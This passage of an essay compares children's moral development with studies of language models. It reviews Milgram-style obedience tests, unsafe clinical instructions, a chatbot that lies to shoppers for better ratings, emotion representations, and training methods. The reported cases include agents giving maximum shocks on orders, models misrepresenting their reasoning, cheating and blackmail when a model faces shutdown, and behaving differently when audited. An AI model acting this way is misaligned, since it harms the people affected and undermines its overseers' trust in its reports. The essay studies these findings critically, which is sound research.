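Comparing permitted breaches of convention with permitted harms would show how models understand permission. Researchers could reward some models for breaking a harmless house rule and others for giving advice that injures a third person, and tell half of each group that the company allows it. The permission would be plain, with no mention of an educational purpose or evil characters. They would then look for misconduct in other situations. If models understood permission as children do, it would stop misconduct from spreading after training on the house rule, but would leave most of the spread after training on harmful advice. If permission stopped both equally, the models would be treating it as an explanation for whatever they had learned to do, whether or not it injured anyone.

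## Does knowing the difference make a model act on it?

A five-year-old may say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and then hit a boy to get his truck that same afternoon. To study this gap, psychologists tell children about somebody who hurts another child to get something, and ask how the culprit feels. Before the age of six or seven, children often answer "happy", because the culprit got what they wanted. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer pattern.

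Smetana and Ball (2017), in *Young Children's Moral Judgments, Justifications, and Emotion Attributions in Peer Relationship Contexts*, interviewed 160 children, nearly all aged four to nine, about physical harm, hurt feelings and unfair sharing when the victim was a friend, an acquaintance, a disliked classmate or a bully. Whoever the victim was, the children thought these acts were wrong regardless of rules and authority, mostly for reasons of welfare or fairness. But they expected the culprit to feel worse after harming a friend, and happier after harming a disliked classmate than after harming an acquaintance or a bully. This partly fits Byrnes's idea that an enemy's suffering is rewarding, though a bully might be expected to count as an enemy too.

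These children were predicting someone else's feelings, which is only indirect evidence of how they would act themselves. An earlier study that Smetana and Ball cite found that children were less likely to say the culprit would feel happy when they imagined themselves as the culprit. Still, a child can evidently give Turiel's moral pattern of answers without expecting the act to feel bad. A language model might likewise label and judge acts correctly but have nothing that makes it act on those judgments, as seems to be true of some psychopathic offenders.

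### When a model changes its mind

Some models choose differently when a story gives them a reason to break a rule. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about rules such as "Do not kill" and "Do not break the law". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

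Each model answered each version 60 times, with three wordings of the question and the two options in both orders. The measure was a subtraction:

shift = probability of breaking the rule (variation) − probability of breaking it (plain version)

If a model killed the gang leader in 12 of 60 answers to the plain version and in 18 of 60 when the hostages were its family, the shift would be 10 percentage points.

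In the plain versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all shifted toward breaking it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that kept the rules more strictly in the plain versions shifted about as much as the others, so a good record on plain cases is weak evidence that a model is steady. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

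People shift too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the average shift was 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for consequences. Most of the models, by contrast, responded most strongly to consequences.

This kind of shift can be good judgment. A doctor who normally keeps patients' secrets should probably break one to prevent a murder. It is less clear that spelling out the consequences should change a model's answer about the hostages. Their lives were already at stake in the plain version, so a model that had weighed them properly would have little reason to reconsider. Sauter and Schirmer's repeated questions rule out the simplest kind of instability, in which the answer depends on which option comes first. But all three variations favor breaking the rule, so a model that weighs reasons looks the same as one that goes along with whatever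 the story emphasizes.

To tell these apart, researchers could add a reason to keep the rule, such as that the police are about to free the hostages, and see whether the model shifts back. They could also add an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the color of the building. A model with good judgment would respond to the news about the police but not to the color. Matching people's shifts would be weaker evidence, because people can be swayed by the wrong things too. Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to turn a model's sensitivity up or down by changing its internal state, but this helps only after someone has decided how much sensitivity is right.

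The dilemmas also mix harm with convention. Smuggling an illegal medicine to a sick child breaks the law and may hurt nobody, so a shift toward breaking rules isn't always a shift toward harm. And in every case the model only picks an option, without carrying it out.

### Principled reasons

Models' stated reasons are often more impressive than most people's. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of a man who considers stealing a drug. They used three prompts for each dilemma, one plain, one asking the model to think step by step, and one asking it to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at stage 1, through keeping society's rules at stage 4, to universal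 principles at stage 6.

The judges put 86 percent of the models' answers at stages 5 and 6 and 10 percent at stage 4. Kasat and colleagues place about 20 percent of people at stages 5 and 6 and about half at stage 4. The scores varied little between dilemmas or ways of asking. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned how mature moral argument sounds without going through the development that normally produces it.

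The scores alone don't support such a strong conclusion. A model learns from adults' writing, including philosophers' discussions of these dilemmas, so we wouldn't expect it to pass through a child's stages even if it reasoned well. Kasat and colleagues also take the similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models weren't reasoning, but a person who applied the same principles to all six dilemmas would score consistently too. They attribute the lofty style to alignment training but tested no base models for comparison.

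The models' reasons mostly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including gpt-oss-120B and Llama 4 Scout, more often gave principled reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage. But Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their decisions, because a person at any stage might steal the drug or leave it. A high-stage reason for a "low-stage" choice therefore needn't be inconsistent. The reporting is also careless in places. One caption gives the models' divergence from the human pattern as roughly 0.20 to 0.76, while another puts every model above 0.60.

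Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments that give better grounds for distrusting stated reasons. In those experiments, models explained their answers fluently but misrepresented how they had reached them. The children who judged the aliens may have done something similar when they said that harmless acts hurt somebody. A good explanation is weak evidence of how a model or a child will act, so it is better to observe what they do.

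### At the shock generator

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor, who pleaded for the experiment to stop and eventually fell silent. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter said the experiment had to continue. In the best-known version, 65 percent of volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. But Milgram ran 24 versions, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* points out that a clear majority gave every shock in only some of them.

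This tests whether authority independence affects conduct. Anyone who thinks an authority can't make it all right to hurt people has a reason to stop when the victim pleads, whatever the experimenter says.

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa described a version of the experiment for AI agents in the CTech interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team put agents based on Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT in the volunteer's place, without telling them that the experiment was a simulation. In 79 percent of the 80 runs, the agents went to 450 volts. They later rated the higher voltages as less moral, which Ben-Zion takes as a sign that they knew they had done wrong.

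That doesn't quite follow. Rating 450 volts as worse than 15 shows a sense of severity, which social domain theorists distinguish from authority independence. An agent that thought the experimenter's orders excused every shock could give the same ratings. Also, when an agent refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which may have encouraged it to obey, since humans are well known for obeying in this situation.

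Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, found much less obedience. They tested 11 open-weight models with 12 shock buttons and scripted both the experimenter and the victim. The model had to start each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and could then add a comment. When the model refused, the experimenter insisted up to five times per trial, and the trial ended if the model still refused.

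In the condition closest to Milgram's experiment, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or about 20 percent. Three models accounted for 63 of the 65. In another condition, a program deleted the model's comments from the conversation before its next turn, as agent software sometimes does to save space. Deleting the comments raised the rate to 32 percent. The table shows how many of each model's 30 trials ended with the final shock.

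| Model | Own comments kept | Own comments deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.5-Air | 0 each | 0 each |

DeepSeek-V3 went from never giving the final shock to giving it in more than half of its trials when its comments were removed and the only record it could see of its earlier actions was a column of "PRESSED". Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern their earlier actions set. Some psychologists similarly explain Milgram's results by saying that people tend to carry on with something they have begun. The models' results fit this explanation fairly well. When a program inserted "PRESSED" as the model's own reply on every other turn and left the model's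 comments in place, the rate of final shocks rose to 31 percent. When the experimenter's last demand was a threat to shut the model down, the rate stayed at about 18 percent.

If that explanation is right, a model may recognize the harm at every step and still press the next button. But Pihlakas and Dagohoy haven't tested the explanation directly or checked whether the differences between conditions are statistically significant. Some of the shocks may also have come from how the program handled formatting errors. It discarded any reply that broke the required format and asked again, so a refusal in the wrong format could end in a shock. Depending on the condition, between 33 and 62 percent of gpt-oss-120B's replies broke the format, and the researchers think most of these were refusals.

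A model that stops before the last button may still have been willing to hurt someone. In the condition closest to Milgram's, Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock but got to about the fifth button on average. MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused from the start.

### Was it the authority?

The experimenter gave orders in every condition that Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran, so their results can't show how much his authority contributed. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, included a comparison without pressure from an authority. They gave 20 models hospital cases with two safe options and two unsafe ones, such as ignoring an allergy alert, and collected more than 10 million answers. Some prompts added pressure, such as a superior's command or an assurance that somebody else would take responsibility, while a neutral version added none.

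The models chose an unsafe option 14.3 percent of the time in the neutral version and 16.0 percent of the time when a superior gave the order. Omar and colleagues emphasize that authority consistently produced the most harm, but it added less than two percentage points. That small difference doesn't show that the models judged for themselves, because in the cases based on real discharge notes, the story itself contained an unsafe request, such as skipping a patient's follow-up tests to reduce the workload. Many models may have complied with such a request even when it came from nobody in particular.

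A short reminder to verify or escalate anything that conflicted with policy or patient safety had a much larger effect, cutting unsafe choices in the discharge cases from 46.6 to 24.5 percent. Perhaps the models could recognize the danger but didn't take it into account until reminded. But the safe options included asking for guidance, so the reminder also nearly gave away the answer.

Models that respond to rank may have learned to do so from people. The computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini says in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that agents copy the power dynamics of human conversations.

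Models' training data also includes accounts of Milgram's experiment, so an agent that gives the final shock may be acting out a famous story. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) examined this problem using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the room gives the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the instructions described an ordinary group task, but it did so 83.3 percent of the time when they called the task a replication of Asch's experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

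Bose didn't test Milgram's experiment, or whether a model behaves the same way when it has to recognize an experiment on its own. The name "Asch conformity experiment" may also work as an instruction to conform. Still, the result makes high obedience rates hard to interpret in a scene as famous as Milgram's. Low rates are hard to interpret too, because models refuse more when they suspect an audit, according to evidence Bose cites.

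A test that used an unfamiliar story and included a harmless order for comparison would be more informative. It could use the school principal's two orders, to ignore the style guide and to delete the note about a pupil's nut allergy. A model that obeyed both, or refused both, wouldn't be acting on the distinction.

The victims in these experiments are fictional, but in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on a real software maintainer, someone who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. A single case can't show how common this is.

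### Something that does the work of concern

In Blair's theory, children come to avoid hurting people because they find other people's distress unpleasant. Something inside a model might affect its behavior in a similar way, whether or not the model feels anything.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the directions for care and harmfulness described earlier, these are patterns that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Anthropic's shorter account, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the example of a user who writes that everything is terrible. The pattern for "loving" becomes active before Claude starts its sympathetic reply and stays active while it writes. Other patterns change as the situation a user describes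 becomes more dangerous. Strengthening patterns for positive emotions also changed what the model preferred, so these patterns affect its behavior.

This is closer to what Blair describes than labeling an act as harmful is, because a sign of distress activates a pattern that can influence what the model does next. But the patterns also respond to the emotions of characters in a text. The "loving" pattern may mainly help Claude find the right tone, as a novelist needs to understand tenderness to write a tender scene. And the sad person in the example is the user, whom post-training has taught Claude to treat kindly. A harder test would involve someone who gets hurt outside the conversation.

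Not all of these patterns favor good conduct. According to Pihlakas and Dagohoy, Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening "desperation" or suppressing "calm" contributed to cheating on tasks the model kept failing and to blackmail when it faced shutdown, which are things desperate people do too. Anthropic suggests that models may develop these patterns because training pushes them to act like a character with human traits. If so, they could acquire human motives for harming people as well as for sparing them. In *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Stanford, Luo Lab calls it debatable whether any of this can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

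Researchers could use the principal's two orders again to test whether such a pattern functions like concern. They would look for a pattern, perhaps one related to fear or sympathy, that becomes active for the allergy note but not for the style guide, and stays active after the principal gives permission. Then they would weaken it. If the model became more willing to delete the note but treated the style guide as before, the pattern would be restraining the model roughly as a dislike of tears is supposed to restrain a child. If nothing changed, the model's restraint would have to come from something else, such as a general habit of refusing requests that look risky.

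## Attempts to supply victims, partners and reasons in training

The rater who approved the weedkiller advice never found out that the spray had ruined the neighbor's vegetables. A child who damages something usually hears about it, from the victim or from an adult who points at the broken toy. Researchers have tried to bring training closer to the child's experience by showing raters what an answer led to, giving models other agents to deal with, and attaching reasons to rules. Several of these methods made models behave better in general. None of the experiments seems to have tested whether the models also got better at telling harm from convention, so we have to judge that mostly from how each method works.

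### Rating advice after the purchase

A shopper asks a store's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the store has none. If the chatbot claims that one of the sets has 8K, the shopper buys it, gives the chatbot a high rating and discovers at home that the claim was false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary ratings reward such claims, because a rater who judges an answer immediately has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

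In a proposed method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice and a language model predicts what happens next. A judge decides which of two conversations was better only after this simulation. The model that predicts the outcome doesn't have to see the conversation, so the chatbot's wording can't bias it toward a better outcome.

Liang and colleagues scored how well each customer did. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an item without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. In this made-up example, the customer believes the chatbot and expects a fairly good deal.

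| Chatbot's answer | Score the shopper expects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely says a set has 8K | 0.8 | −1 |
| Admits that no set has 8K | 0 | 0 |

Immediate ratings favor the lie, and ratings given in hindsight favor the truth.

The researchers trained two small Llama models as chatbots, with a larger Llama model playing the customer and the judge and supplying the outcomes. Under immediate ratings, the simulated customers grew more satisfied during training while their actual scores fell. Under hindsight ratings, both rose. In a study of 200 people, participants at first rated the two kinds of chatbot almost equally, giving an average of 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the one trained on hindsight ratings. Once buyers learned whether their item met the requirements, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept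 or returned the item, was 64 percent with the immediate-ratings chatbot and 23 percent with the hindsight-ratings chatbot. Hindsight training on shopping alone also made the models somewhat more truthful and more careful with private information on general tests.

This method comes closer than ordinary ratings to giving the model a victim's reaction. But the person who gets hurt is the customer, who was in the conversation. The neighbor with the vegetables was outside it, so a judge would learn about him only if the simulation included the spray drifting over the fence, which the method doesn't rule out.

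The chatbot became more honest in the shopping experiments, but they included no conventions, so they can't show whether it learned what kind of rule honesty is. In principle, the method should help distinguish honesty from a convention. A simulation of the week after a stray exclamation mark would presumably show no harm, so a judge who sees outcomes has a basis for treating the exclamation mark differently from a lie, but the model would still get only a single number.

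### A hundred agreeable neighbors

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* that language models learn in social isolation, whereas people learn values by dealing with others. To supply this interaction, they built three simulated societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid, running on OpenAI models of the time. One agent answered a controversial question, nearby agents rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the first agent revised it. This produced about 169,000 training examples, including the bad answers, the criticism and the revisions.

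The researchers used these examples to train Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's first Llama. People then rated its answers from 1 to 10 on how well they fit social values.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions designed to draw out bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Ratings and criticism, without the final stage | 6.56 | 6.59 |
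| Full method | 7.35 | 8.23 |

In the final stage, the model practiced using the criticism to turn a bad answer into a better one. It did better than a model trained on good answers alone, which suggests that criticism and revision taught it something that good examples didn't. Its accuracy at choosing moral actions over immoral ones in short stories also rose from 40 to 78 percent. But the tests didn't compare harmful acts with breaches of convention, or measure whether the model thought anyone could permit them.

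Piaget's children on the playground each stand to lose something in a quarrel. The simulated neighbors on the grid don't want anything from each other, so they are in effect a panel of raters who write comments. Liu and colleagues describe social learning as adjusting one's behavior to make a good impression. In Byrnes's terms, that is approval reward without sympathy reward, which would make it better suited to teaching the dress code than to teaching why hitting is wrong.

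Later simulations have varied who takes part. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, mentions moral discussions and political debates in which the models follow a preset format, another difference from playground quarrels. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, come closest to including a victim. They have one model play every role in a scene around a user's request, so that it can consider the social consequences before it answers, and then train the model on the results. If a user asked how to get even with a neighbor, the neighbor could appear in the scene. In 875 ratings, which again measured how good the answers were in general, users preferred a trained model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

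All of these methods start with a model that has already been trained on its corpus, while children have partners from the beginning. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) gave a small model a partner from the start of training, when its parameters were still random. After every three steps of ordinary prediction, the model tried to finish a sentence and a trained teacher model finished the same sentence. A reward favored text that was advanced for that stage of training. On one corpus, the learner got halfway to mastering common words after about 130 steps, compared with about 870 for a model that only predicted text, though the advantage was smaller at stricter levels of mastery. The experiment rewarded fluency and didn't measure moral learning. But it does show that a model could act and get a response before it has been trained on its whole corpus, which is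 what Aydin and colleagues say is missing.

### Another player with something to lose

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each player's choice can make the other lose something, even if it is only points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters on repeated rounds of this game. They left the game's name out of the prompt and called the moves "action1" and "action2", so the model couldn't just recall what people write about cooperation.

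The researchers compared several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. A third reward, which they call deontological, ignored points and subtracted 3 whenever the model defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

| Model's move, partner's move | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 |
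| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 |

Of the rewards in these experiments, the utilitarian one is the closest to sympathy, because it counts the partner's loss as the model's own. The deontological reward is more like a scolding, since it would work the same way for a rule that protected nobody.

Each reward had roughly the intended effect. Against a partner that copied the model's previous move, the selfish model learned to defect, the utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. Models that had first learned to be selfish became more cooperative when the researchers switched to a moral reward. These behaviors also carried over to four other games in which the moves had new names.

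In one of those games, the two players could get the highest joint score only by defecting, but the utilitarian model went on cooperating. If it had learned to care about the partner's points, it should have switched, so it had probably learned a rule in favor of cooperating. This may be because, in the table, cooperating earns the utilitarian model 2 points more than defecting whatever the partner does, so during training it never needed to take account of what happened to the partner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two labels they had used in training, the model couldn't adjust and its behavior changed, which also suggests that it had learned a rule.

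A larger model might do better. So might one trained on games in which the kind move varies, because having to work out each time which move hurts the partner would be more likely to teach it to take the partner into account.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, repeated this kind of training with three larger models. Singh rewarded some for moral moves, as in the earlier study, and others for the quality of their moral reasoning, as judged by another language model. The models then chose between four actions in each of 30 stories about topics like corruption and loyalty. Singh scored the choices for harm, deception and similar faults, so lower scores were better. In some prompts, Singh also pressed the models to drop their principles.

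Without pressure, training made little difference. Under pressure, the score of the largest untrained model (27 billion parameters) worsened by 0.162 on average, while the scores of the two morally trained versions worsened by only about 0.03. In a further experiment that applied this kind of pressure during training, moral rewards made models steadier but random rewards didn't, so practice under pressure wasn't enough by itself.

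But the largest model also got worse at judging whether acts were wrong or excuses reasonable. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 78 to 66.5 percent with either moral reward, and barely changed with a selfish one. The middle-sized model's accuracy rose slightly. Training improved the largest model's conduct but damaged its judgment, the reverse of the five-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong and hits anyway. An accuracy score can't show whether the model had begun to condemn too much or too little. Singh also didn't check the judge's scores for moral reasoning against people's opinions, so some models may have learned only to score well with that particular judge.

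### Why a pointless taboo can help

A simulation suggests that training with fewer conventions would not make it easier for a model to learn about harm. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, put eight agents in a small two-dimensional world where each berry they ate earned 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for agents to work out which berry had poisoned them.

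In one version of this world, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed color, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could punish another, and the target lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the target had broken the taboo and lost 20 if it hadn't. Even a deserved punishment left the group 20 points worse off, but the taboo was still worth having because prompt punishment taught agents to avoid the poison.

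A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. The group did better overall than with the useful taboo alone, even though agents now also lost points for eating good food. Köster and colleagues explain that enforcing a rule, unlike obeying it, takes the same skills whatever the rule is, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at spotting and punishing offenders. Better enforcement then makes it easier to learn what to avoid, including the poison.

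Similarly, a preschooler who hears "we don't wear pajamas here" practices noticing that other people expect something of her, which may help when the next correction is about hitting. But the agents got this benefit without distinguishing the two rules. Breaking either taboo left the same mark, and punishing either violation earned the same reward, so an agent had no reason to treat the taboo on the poisonous berry as more important. The poison also harms only the agent that eats it, so the useful taboo is more like a rule against touching the heater than a rule against hitting.

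The simulation shows that conventions can help a group keep its rules, including the important ones. To help a learner tell conventions from rules about harm, they would also have to provide contrast. A learner has to see a rule lifted to find out that a principal can lift some rules. Researchers could test this by removing both berry taboos late in the simulation. Agents that had learned something about the poison should go back to eating the harmless berry but keep avoiding the pink one, while agents that had learned only to avoid punishment should eat both.

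### Conduct that later training can undo

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a simpler learner than the berry-eating agents, which learned from each other. This learner's environment sometimes rewards finishing a task and sometimes rewards following a rule of conduct. The learner keeps count of which choice was rewarded in each kind of situation and chooses accordingly. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

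They compare a learner that keeps counts with one that gives the task and the rule fixed weights, which is closer to adding two scores together. With fixed weights, a valuable enough task always outweighs the rule. Suppose breaking the rule counts for −5 and the agent's probability of breaking it is 1 / (1 + exp(−(task value − 5))). A task worth 2 gives a probability of about 5 percent, and a task worth 10 gives more than 99 percent, even if people never approve of breaking that rule. A learner that keeps counts avoids this problem because its probability of breaking a rule falls toward zero if nobody ever rewards a breach.

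But later training can undo what people taught the learner. In this made-up case, the learner starts as if it had seen each choice rewarded once, and people then reward it 98 times for keeping the rule. It now breaks the rule 1 time in 100. If developers move it to a setting that rewards only finished tasks, 12 rounds raise the rate to 13 in 112, or about 12 percent, and 98 rounds raise it to 50 percent. The more thoroughly people have taught the learner, the longer a complete reversal takes, but violations become more common well before that. Reversal takes fewer rounds if the learner forgets old experience. Brennan and colleagues based their results on mathematics and very small neural networks, and they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

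The alternative is a built-in prohibition, which no later reward can change. An agent with such a prohibition on hitting would refuse to hit even if the teacher allowed it, so its behavior would look like authority independence. But it would also refuse to join a friendly boxing match or shove somebody out of the path of a car. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on how bad a violation would be and how sure the designer is of the rule.

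Neither kind of agent uses the idea of harm. The learner separates rules by how often people reward breaking them, which matches Turiel's distinction only roughly. The learner would treat a dress code that nobody ever relaxes as absolute. If people rewarded the abuse of military trainees as often as Kelly and colleagues' participants accepted it when it wasn't prohibited, the learner would carry out the abuse more than half the time.

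### From advice to prohibition

Advice against an unwise act can turn into a prohibition when people pass it on without reasons. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* describes experiments in which people learned about an unwise act, such as eating poisonous berries, and then taught others, who taught others in turn. The first participants heard nothing about whether the act was allowed. By the fourth generation, participants reliably concluded that it was forbidden and that people who did it should be punished. Teachers had increasingly left out the facts and passed on bare commands such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", and learners tended to interpret these as prohibitions.

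A reward score gives a learner even less information than "don't". If people who hear only a command confuse foolish acts with forbidden ones, a learner that gets only a number could easily confuse different kinds of forbidden acts. In the preschools Nucci and Turiel studied, by contrast, the form of a correction was a clue to the kind of rule, because adults mostly gave commands when a child broke a convention but talked about the victim when somebody got hurt.

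Developers now give models reasons too, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. These reasons may change how a model treats a rule, or only how it talks. When Minder and colleagues added moral comments to a corpus, the comments affected models' choices, but the researchers didn't compare comments about harm with comments about custom.

Reward can also shape which reasons a model relies on. *MoralReason* (2025) reports training models to reason about dilemmas according to a chosen ethical theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the model trained on duty-based ethics raised its score for matching that theory from 0.207 to 0.657, while its score for matching virtue ethics ended at only 0.079. Training for utilitarian reasoning also worked, but training for virtue ethics was difficult. This is evidence that a model can apply a style of moral reasoning to new cases. That ability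 does little to help a model distinguish harm from convention, because a model that has learned to talk about duties can do so for a rule about pajamas as readily as for a rule about punching.

Researchers could test whether reasons teach the distinction by training three models on the same rules with different explanations. The first model's training text would explain that hitting is wrong because it hurts and that the dress code exists because the school adopted it. The second's would explain that both rules exist because the school adopted them, and the third's would give no reasons. Researchers would then give all three models the story about fepping, with and without permission from the head of the camp. If the first model did best, the reasons would have taught it something about how rules work. If it only gave better explanations, it would have learned which reasons sound good, like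 the children who judged the aliens.

### The simulated neighbor

In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the outcome of the advice, and in Pang and colleagues' scenes, the model that gives the advice also plays the person it might hurt. A simulated neighbor complains about his vegetables because neighbors in the training corpus complain about such things. If the simulating model hasn't learned that the spray drifts onto the vegetables, the simulated vegetables survive, and the judge approves the advice just as the uninformed rater did.

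Simulation can still help a model use what it knows. A model may have been trained on text about drifting weedkiller sprays but fail to use that knowledge when somebody asks about weeds. Simulating the following week could prompt it to do so, much as a short reminder about patient safety reduced unsafe choices in the hospital cases. But simulation can't correct mistakes in the training text. A model trained only on the letters of slave owners would probably simulate enslaved people who were content, and rewards based on their contentment would strengthen the error.

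The boy with the truck cries whatever the teacher allows, but a simulated victim's reaction might depend on permission. If the simulating model's prompt says that the company has approved an answer, the model may produce a calmer neighbor, because people in its corpus often put up with what the authorities allow. Researchers could check this by running the same scene with and without the approval, and could prevent it by hiding the approval from the simulator, as Liang and colleagues suggest hiding the conversation. The neighbor would then complain about the spray whatever the company had said, and a judge who took his complaints into account would score the answer accordingly. In that respect, these scores might teach the distinction better than ratings from people who follow the company's guidelines.

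The simulated neighbor would only repeat what people have already written about harm. If an answer causes damage that nobody has described, the simulation will leave that damage out, and the developers will learn of it only by asking the real neighbor.
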